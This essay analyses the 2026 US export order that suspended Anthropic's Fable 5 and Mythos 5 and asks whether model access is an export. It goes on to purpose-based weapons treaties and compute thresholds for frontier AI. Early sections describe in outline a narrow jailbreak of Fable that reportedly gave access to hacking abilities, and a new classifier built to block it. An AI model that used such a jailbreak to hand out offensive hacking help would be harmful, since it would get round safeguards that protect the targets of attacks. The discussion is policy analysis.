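On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the export regulations, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is not a US citizen or lawful permanent resident, or any company not incorporated in the United States. The order therefore covered some of Anthropic's staff in California.

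Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 export control act lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets BIS send an "is informed" notice if there is an unacceptable risk that somebody will divert an item to military intelligence in certain countries.

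Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites an export control expert who said the department had never used the first power before. The second is a catch-all that BIS introduced in January 2021. Lutnick named military intelligence users in China and Russia as a concern and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but did not describe the evidence.

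Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including American customers, whom the order didn't cover. It had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Its older models stayed online. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had been testing the new models for safety, was among those who lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

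### Two accounts of one Friday

The next day, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reported Sacks as saying that the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once the company fixed the problem. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that another official told Politico the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

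The government also thought the flaw was serious. Officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026) that the jailbreak gave users access to the more powerful model's full hacking abilities, and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A commentary in Lawfare criticised Anthropic for this too.

People close to Anthropic dispute nearly all of this. One told Fox Business that the first call gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had spent weeks before the launch testing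 the safeguards with the government and others. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

Anthropic later tested the method on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

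Both sides could be partly right. The jailbreak may have revealed nothing new, and officials may reasonably have worried that someone who found a narrow jailbreak in three days would find a wider one in three weeks. Settling whether the company refused to act would take records of the calls. The government hasn't published its technical findings either, so outsiders must rely mostly on the company's tests.

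In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the two were already in court when the export order was issued. Some observers suspected that the order was another punishment. But officials told Fox Business that they had singled out Fable because it was the first test case for an executive order of 2 June, which set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government before release.

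### Release in two steps

Two weeks after the order, on 26 June, Lutnick eased it for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the annex at any time. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

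On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. As far as is publicly known, no export order was involved. OpenAI would have known what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and both models were back the following day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three things that Anthropic had agreed to do:

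- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick wrote that the department could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, by the company's account, agreed that both were extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passes them to an older model. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for government research.

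These terms differ greatly from those of a normal export licence, which deals with who may receive an item. Here the government used a licence requirement to get changes to a product and a say in later ones. It may be sensible for a government to want this, but the military-intelligence rule does not cover how a company should design its safeguards, and in August five senators asked the administration what legal authority it had for changes of this kind.

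### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. The company is American, but some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada, and its product depended on Fable 5. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

Legion argued that the order went beyond the export control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Legion also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under a separate emergency powers law.

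The company dropped the case after access returned. Spencer Fane represented Legion, and its *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency can switch off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No judge ruled on that question, and an order that lasts eighteen days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

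### Is answering a prompt an export?

The order makes sense only if letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. Under the regulations, a company exports an item by sending it out of the country, or by releasing technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone using Fable sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer, but sees none of the model's weights, architecture or source code.

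BIS's record mostly favours Anthropic here. Mayer Brown counts three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In 2016 BIS added that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. That suggests many members thought BIS lacked that power, although legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

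The government has two reasonable arguments. The first is about distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Enough access might then amount to handing over some of the technology. The essay in the Harvard Law Review counters with an analogy to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The rule on deemed exports excludes object code, even though an engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

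The other argument is that a model's answers might be exports, even if the model is not. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. An explanation of how to build a controlled hacking tool might therefore count. This seems the better argument, but it would justify controls only on particular answers, whereas Lutnick's letter covered the whole model, including unrelated uses such as help with tax returns.

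| What happens | What the foreign person gets | An export, on BIS's earlier approach? |
|---|---|---|
| A company in Brazil downloads the weights | A working copy of the model | Yes |
| A French engineer in California works on the weights | Direct access to the technology | Probably, as a deemed export |
| A programmer in Toronto asks a question | An answer | No |
| The same programmer gets instructions for a controlled hacking tool | Information that may itself be controlled | Possibly, but only for that answer |

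Not every export needs a licence, so even if there was an export, the question of which control applies remains. Anthropic also had a possible exemption, because the regulations exclude most published software. The company had never published its models' weights, which weakens that argument, even though hundreds of millions of people could use the models.

The November 2026 rule avoids the problem by requiring a licence for sending chips to the data centre or for changing how the data centre uses them. Both activities involve hardware that the regulations already cover, and BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. Someone who asks Fable a question receives no such hardware, so BIS can't easily use the same method for models.

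### From a few armies to every foreigner

Even if access is an export, section 744.22 is a narrow rule, but Lutnick applied it to every foreign person. The rule covers military-intelligence users from Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and from countries that the United States embargoes or treats as sponsors of terrorism. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's text, officials can require a licence for "specific exports" that pose an unacceptable risk of use by, or diversion to, such users.

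A defender could point to the word "diversion". If Anthropic can't tell who its users are, a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account with a Portuguese address, and a ban limited to China wouldn't stop him. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* includes a similar reading, in which the cautious course is to stop all foreign access first and argue about the technical merits later. Mayer Brown accepts that the reports of what a jailbroken Fable could do gave officials some grounds for concern, but says that a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds has no precedent.

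The order doesn't fit that reasoning very well. It left Americans free to use the model, but an intelligence officer who can fake a Portuguese address can fake an American one. It also barred a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had hired and checked, and could identify. Officials seem to have recognised this, since the 26 June letter let the company's foreign staff use the model again.

The emerging-technology power might support the order better, because it isn't tied to named countries or to military intelligence. But the same section of the act also deals with procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the section required. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in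 July that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reports. That may be true of such letters in general, but it is less clear that it answers a question about the emerging-technology power.

### What a developer could have known

Anthropic could not have learned from any published rule, before it released Fable, that a jailbreak of this kind would lead to a licence requirement. The only number in the regulations was the one for weights, which was unenforced. The executive order of 2 June expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out, and officials had not yet written the tests it called for. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the letter imposed the compulsory approval that the order had ruled out.

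It was also hard to infer afterwards what standard the department had applied. If the trigger was the ability to find those particular vulnerabilities, several models that stayed on sale had it too. If it was the ability of the underlying model, Mythos met the standard, but a safeguard on Fable would not obviously solve the problem. If it was how the company responded when contacted, the standard was not based on a property of the model. The House members asked Lutnick which of the department's criteria distinguished one model from another, and what would get the restriction lifted.

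Kessler defended the decision at the July hearing, saying it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. Asked whether there would be public, industry-wide rules, he said he thought this was "going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't use the voluntary system, and the two remarks together will probably lead companies to use it.

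A notice like this lets BIS act on dangers that no rule yet describes. If officials had found that a public model could shut down hospitals, few people would want them to spend two months collecting comments first. The chip notices of 2022 were equally sudden, but a rule with numerical limits followed six weeks later, and AMD and Nvidia could then read the same entry. On 3 August, the five senators were still asking for the standards, the responsible officials and a way to appeal (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They worried that customers who can't predict American controls will switch to Chinese models.

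Mayer Brown suggests a middle course, in which BIS could identify the technical features that concern it and publish them in the temporary series it used for geospatial software in 2020. The control would take effect quickly and apply to every developer. However, officials would have to describe a dangerous model in words, and they had difficulty describing even the 2020 software, which finds houses in satellite photographs.

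### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on a list of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of one through a website, an app or a programming interface. A similar rule would not have restricted Canadians' use of Anthropic's models in these ways.

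Technology already public through papers or open-source releases is exempt, and other open-source exports would get a simpler licence. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain free to export. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

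Chinese developers can therefore object to the wording while it is still a draft. But remote use remains a large gap, because a foreign intelligence service could use a restricted model through the model's website without anyone exporting anything. The ministry can also act beyond the list, because China's catch-all still applies to unlisted technology that may endanger "national security and interests". If a Chinese model alarmed Beijing as Fable alarmed Washington, Chinese officials could probably send a similar letter.

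## How do the weapons treaties that define by purpose use their lists?

Export law starts from a list and uses purpose to cover what the list misses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, instead defines a chemical weapon by purpose, an approach known as the general purpose criterion. It uses lists mainly to decide which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection.

It is in Article II of the treaty, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or OPCW, publishes and administers. A toxic chemical is any chemical whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception holds only if the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. The same rule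 applies to precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals. There are four groups of permitted purposes:

- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, such as testing gas masks;
- military uses that don't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare, such as rocket fuel;
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

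Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, because waterworks and chemical plants everywhere use it. But The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that chlorine is a chemical weapon when somebody releases it in war, a terrorist attack or any other deliberate attempt to harm a person or animal. The status of tear gas also depends on its use. Police may fire it at rioters, but Article I of the convention bars members from using it "as a method of warfare".

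Article II also contains a design test. It covers munitions and devices "specifically designed" to cause harm through toxic chemicals, so a shell built to spread nerve agent is a chemical weapon even when it is empty.

### What the schedules add

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules in its *Annex on Chemicals*. According to the annex, as reproduced by the OPCW (2019), the schedules identify chemicals for verification and "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". The annex's guidelines for adding chemicals to the schedules also rely on the treaty's definition. One reason for adding a chemical to Schedule 1, the strictest, is that someone has already developed, made, stockpiled or used it as a chemical weapon "as defined in Article II".

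The Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War, were not on any of the treaty's schedules when somebody used one against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The treaty's members agreed to add these agents in November 2019, according to UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to SIPRI.

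That was 27 months after the attack. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, the poisoners could have argued until then that their agent was legal. Under Article II, it was a chemical weapon as soon as someone made it to poison people. Listing it added duties to declare it and accept inspections, but those duties don't determine whether it is a weapon. UNIDIR questions whether the amendment solved the underlying compliance problems or only masked them for a while.

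### Quantity as evidence of purpose

The condition about types and quantities gives officials something they can check, since they can't inspect intentions. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent. If it has five tonnes, the exception no longer applies. Officials don't have to prove what the laboratory was planning, only that the stock doesn't fit the stated purpose.

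Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant can count as a chemical weapons production facility if it makes an unlisted chemical that can be used as a weapon and the country's permitted uses of that chemical don't exceed one tonne a year. Plants able to make less than one tonne are exempt. These thresholds help apply the purpose test to factories, but a smaller amount of the chemical can still be a weapon.

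The quantity of a toxin is good evidence against an army with a stockpile but poor evidence against an assassin, who needs very little. Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, died in a Russian prison in 2024. Two years later, five governments announced that their laboratories had found epibatidine, a toxin from South American frogs, in samples from his body. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) accuses Russia of breaching both the chemical and the biological weapons treaties, which Russia denies.

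In Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026), Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, spoke of needing only 10 milligrams of the toxin, epibatidine. One tonne would be 100 million such doses. Scientists once hoped to turn epibatidine into a painkiller, so a research laboratory holding 10 milligrams would look innocent. The evidence of purpose in this case came from Navalny's body and from his being in state custody.

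### Banned, but hard to inspect

Epibatidine is on no schedule either, but the five governments could still call its use a breach without first getting a list amended. Russia's representative at the OPCW replied that the toxin was outside the organisation's mandate and that toxins belong only under the biological weapons treaty. This argument is weak because Article II covers toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin", and Schedule 1 includes two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin.

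Russia's position is stronger in practice than in law, because routine inspections mostly follow the schedules. Governments must also declare some large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, but the thresholds start at tens of tonnes a year, far more than an assassin needs. Any member state can demand a special inspection of a suspect site in another, which must grant access. No member has ever done so, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. Blum doubts such an inspection would help here, since an ordinary laboratory could have made the toxin and cleaned up before inspectors arrived.

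The purpose criterion bans an unlisted poison from the start, but often nobody discovers the poison until somebody uses it. After that, governments can act on their own. In July 2026 the UK government imposed sanctions on two Russian research centres over the development and production of toxic chemicals for prohibited purposes.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has the same kind of test but no list. Article I bans biological agents and toxins if their type and quantity have "no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include preventing disease and protecting people. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. The wording on agents doesn't mention intention, so a government has to be able to justify what it holds. A vaccine laboratory can easily justify a few vials of anthrax, but would struggle to justify several kilograms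 dried to a fine powder. Because there is no list, no amendment is needed for the ban to apply to an engineered microbe that didn't exist in 1975.

Article I doesn't expressly mention use, but the members reaffirmed at a review conference in 1996 that using such agents or toxins for anything other than peaceful purposes effectively violates it.

The biological treaty has weaker enforcement than the chemical treaty. It has no implementing body or inspectors, and a member that suspects a breach can only complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. The missing list explains at most part of this weakness, because negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001 over much more than which microbes to name. But inspectors would need an agreed way to decide which laboratories to visit first, and the purpose test doesn't provide one.

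### A thumb burn and a chemical weapons charge

Countries that join the chemical weapons treaty must apply its bans to people as well as governments. The US Congress did this in 1998 with a criminal statute that copied the treaty's definition almost word for word. A court can imprison an offender for any number of years, or impose life imprisonment or the death penalty if a victim dies.

In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband was the father of a baby born to her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer and bought potassium dichromate, a chemical used in photographic printing, on Amazon. Over the next few months she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and door knob. Both chemicals can kill in large enough doses, but Bond wanted only to cause a rash.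 Haynes could see the chemicals and nearly always avoided them, but she once burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it with water.

Federal prosecutors charged Bond with mail theft and with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal and received six years in prison. An appeals court upheld the weapons charges, though it admitted that the prosecutors' reading of the law would make every American kitchen cupboard a potential weapons cache.

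In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to reverse that judgment, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that states normally punish local crimes, so the Court wanted a clear indication that Congress had meant to make this one a federal matter. He found none. On the prosecutors' reading, a parent who thinks about poisoning the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would be guilty of possessing a chemical weapon. Roberts thought the definition was so much broader than the normal idea of a chemical weapon that its breadth made the statute ambiguous.

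Roberts therefore turned to the ordinary meaning of the words. He wrote that an educated speaker of English would not describe Bond's revenge as an attack with a chemical weapon. He also observed that her chemicals bore little resemblance to the deadly ones in the treaty's annex. That comparison gives the schedules some weight as a guide to meaning, although the annex disclaims that role. Pennsylvania's assault laws would probably have covered her conduct. Earlier federal prosecutions had mostly involved terrorist plots or substances that could harm many people, and Roberts left the government free to bring such cases. He did not decide what the treaty itself covers, though he doubted that its drafters had conduct like Bond's in mind.

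Justice Antonin Scalia, joined on this point by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the statute "utterly clear". He reasoned that Bond's chemicals were chemical weapons because they can cause death or harm and she had not used them for a peaceful purpose. In his view, courts have to apply Congress's definition of a term, however odd the result. He would still have ruled for Bond, because he thought the Constitution gave Congress no power to punish what she did.

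He also argued that the majority had turned a "merely broad" statute into one that was "broad and unintelligible", because people who handle toxic chemicals would have to guess whether an ordinary person would associate their conduct with chemical warfare. The statute prohibits eleven activities, including possession and stockpiling, but Roberts's test depends on how somebody used a chemical, so it is little help when someone has only stored it.

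Scalia seems right about the text, though the majority reached a more sensible result than the text would give. The treaty's definition has no minimum level of harm. Its drafters could leave one out because the treaty binds governments, and no government was likely to start a diplomatic dispute over such a minor case. Once Congress applied the same words to everyone in the country, the law needed a limit. Congress hadn't written one, so the Court had to improvise one.

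The number of victims wouldn't have worked as that limit, because under the treaty, poisoning even one person with a toxic agent counts as using a chemical weapon. The Arms Control Association pointed this out after the first attack on Navalny in 2020. Roberts likewise counted assassination among the statute's core concerns.

### When is an incapacitating gas law enforcement?

A purpose-based ban also depends on what the permitted purposes mean. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an incapacitating chemical into a Moscow theatre where Chechen militants were holding hundreds of people. A US State Department statement carried by LatestLY put the number of dead hostages at 129.

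Ending a hostage crisis is normally considered law enforcement, which the treaty permits but does not define. The treaty defines riot control agents as unlisted chemicals whose effects wear off soon after exposure. But it permits law enforcement "including" riot control, which suggests that the police may use other chemicals. The State Department worried that some governments were using this exemption to hide work on weapons.

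The OPCW's scientific advisers looked at chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the opioid fentanyl. Doctors can use these safely under controlled conditions, but according to the OPCW (2021), the safety margin can be very low when they are sprayed into the air. The gas spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the police need it to work fast, so a dose that knocks out an armed man within seconds may kill a child nearby.

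In March 2020, the OPCW's Executive Council put off a decision that a group of states had proposed on the question. Russia's alternative, recorded in slides by Dando (2020), was to study the subject at length, define terms such as "law enforcement purposes" and amend the treaty, including Article II. That alternative would have given Russia a veto, because a single negative vote can defeat an amendment to the treaty's articles.

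The members took the quicker route on 1 December 2021, by 85 votes to 10, with about half of the 193 voting neither for nor against. The decision, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), states that such use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It names no chemicals and doesn't change Article II. It applies only to aerosols, so it doesn't settle whether police could inject somebody with the same drug, and it doesn't affect medicine or other permitted purposes. Because the understanding rests on current science, the advisers must keep the subject under review.

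Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision contradicted the treaty and didn't specify which chemicals it banned. He told TASS that there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming, pharmaceuticals and other fields. The second objection is weak because the decision bans only one way of using these chemicals, so it doesn't affect farms or hospitals. A list would also have encouraged chemists to look for an opioid that wasn't on it.

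His first objection is more serious. The majority narrowed a permitted purpose without amending the treaty, and the states that voted against can argue that an "understanding" they rejected doesn't bind them. They can also keep studying the same drugs as medicines, and inspectors would then again have to judge from the types and quantities whether the stock was meant for patients.

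## Can purpose and design language back up a numerical definition of frontier AI?

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose, but most legal definitions of frontier AI start with training compute. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, explains that regulating dangerous abilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Before training starts, however, they can estimate how many operations it will take.

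Belfield also proposes that the United States, its allies and private companies carry out frontier training runs as a joint project. If that consortium had a monopoly, every other developer would need to know which models it may not train. A limit on the number of operations used in training answers this for most developers, but purpose and design language would have to cover the remaining cases.

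### The numbers in use

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, in the words of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but it presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

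New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety protocols. It defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (quoted in Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, adaptable to a range of tasks and "designed for generality of output". Amendments signed in March brought the law into line with California's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

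American state law already combines a numerical threshold with a design test. A model has to meet both, just as centrifuge drives on the nuclear trigger list must meet both kinds of test. The design test can therefore exclude a huge specialised model from the definition, but it can't bring in a small general-purpose one.

Treaty proposals go further than these laws because they would ban some training altogether. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four that set limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the most detailed one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute considers AI much smarter than people a threat to human survival. Under the draft agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop everyone from training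 large models. The other three proposals, all from 2025, are *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

| Law or proposal | Limit in operations | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Published safety protocols, for large developers |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Monitoring and prior approval |
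| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | Ban |
| *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ | Licence |
| *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | Ban |

The highest training limit for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they admit, nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities.

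### What the numbers miss

Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, both below the EU's limit.

Experts even disagree about whether a compute limit should rise or fall over time. Belfield describes the 10²⁶ threshold as one that governments mean to raise, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's limit to 10²⁶ and notes that training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a limit has to fall to keep covering the same dangerous abilities. Both positions make sense because "frontier" can mean the best models of the day or every model above a fixed level of danger. A consortium's founders would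 have to choose one meaning before they could say what a backstop clause is for.

Distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's ability with a fraction of the computing. New York's original text, signed in December 2025, covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and runs at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, $5 million buys about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could distil a fairly large model without exceeding the threshold. The amended definition that Pozza and colleagues quote doesn't mention distillation.

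Heavy post-training raises a similar problem. A developer can train an existing model further, for example to reason for longer or to write attack code. If the law counts only the new run, the total looks small. California's act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its limit. Scher and colleagues instead set a separate cap of 10²³ for further training, partly because 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025 and anyone could download many of them.

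None of these limits counts the computing done when a model is used. A model may solve a hard problem by making a thousand attempts and choosing the best, but its training total is the same as if it had tried once. Scher and colleagues define a training run as computing that changes a model's parameters, which excludes these attempts. In August 2025, they thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance superintelligence much through use alone. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that judgement needs to be reassessed.

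Developers can also split a training run between companies, countries or cloud providers. Ansari points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check for splitting, distillation or fine-tuning.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that compute is a poor measure of danger because small, specialised systems can be effective weapons. Ukraine's army uses models with only millions of parameters, on small computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as a leading Nvidia chip. A data set of Chinese origin is used to train software to recognise the radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. Both are dangerous uses of AI, but most people would not call them frontier AI. A consortium that controlled all the largest models would have no effect on either, and governments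 would still need ordinary controls on weapons technology.

### What the numbers catch needlessly

A numerical threshold can also cover models that few people fear. Gupta and Reddie mention large systems with no plausible route to weapons use, and a very large weather model would be one. Published weather models have probably stayed well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, so this is mostly a future problem there, but it could arise much sooner under a monitoring threshold of 10²².

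Scher and colleagues deal with such cases through exemptions. Their technical body could authorise training above the ban's threshold for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it considers safe. Another article permits and encourages research on specific applications, including climate modelling, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The draft uses a number to decide which models are covered and then exempts some of them based on purpose, much as the 2013 American definition catches parts and then releases some of them.

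### Five draft clauses

Suppose a treaty allows only the consortium to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. The table lists five ways to back up that rule. They are illustrative drafts, not text from any law or proposal.

| Clause | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Only the consortium may train a model for the purpose of matching its own best general-purpose model. Anyone who exceeds the limit has that purpose unless they prove otherwise. |
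| Capability | Only the consortium may train a model designed to reach the levels in the annex for AI research, hacking or weapons design. A model above the limit counts as designed for this unless its developer proves otherwise. |
| Splitting | If developers divide or move training in order to stay below the limit, all the operations count together. |
| Designation | The technical body may bring a model below the limit under this rule, or release one above it, on the evidence of tests. It must publish its reasons. |
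| Methods | Above 10²² operations, other developers may use only the training methods on the approved list. |

The superintelligence draft has a provision similar to the purpose clause. If somebody develops AI without authorisation and breaks the training limits, Scher and colleagues would have governments assume that the aim is superintelligence. The number then serves as proof of purpose, as five tonnes of nerve agent would under the chemical treaty. Inspectors wouldn't have to investigate motives, but the assumption doesn't apply to runs within the limits. For those, the purpose clause would depend on budgets, internal targets and messages, the same sort of evidence that American exporters have to keep about what a part was for.

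Purpose tests also miss accidents. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty protocol on blinding lasers bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, but doesn't try to stop anyone from making one by accident. They think an accident with superintelligence could kill everyone, so the first article of their proposed agreement also forbids activities that "materially advance" towards it, whatever the developer intends.

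The capability clause is a design test, because nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it exists. The evidence would be the training data, the tests that engineers chose to track progress and the results they hoped for. An intended capability is more concrete than a general purpose. A company that pays experts to write ten thousand hacking exercises can hardly deny that it wants a model to be good at hacking. But a company may produce a model that is good at hacking without trying to, since finding flaws in software is similar to ordinary programming.

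Scher and colleagues also start with a design test and find that it isn't enough. They define AI chips as those "designed primarily for AI computations", but the definition may also include hardware made for another purpose that people can effectively repurpose. The second part requires only that a chip be suitable for AI, which is the broadest reading of "specially designed" and could cover gaming cards. In their notes, they accept that no bright line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, and they fall back on total computing capacity. Any cluster that somebody could configure for AI and that is more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored facility. Here a number backs up the design wording, probably better than a longer definition would.

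Under the splitting clause, officials only have to know why the developer used two runs instead of one, not what it ultimately wanted. American banking law similarly makes it a crime to break up cash deposits to avoid a reporting threshold. The superintelligence draft bars governments from scattering or reassigning chips to avoid the cluster limit, and from rotating small stocks between sites to defeat monitoring. It also restricts research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the compute thresholds. The splitting clause applies the same idea to the operations themselves.

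### Letting an authority decide

Article 51 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already lets the European Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that limit. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. An annex lists what it should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. A company whose model is above the limit can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The limit therefore sets an initial classification, which the Commission can change in either direction.

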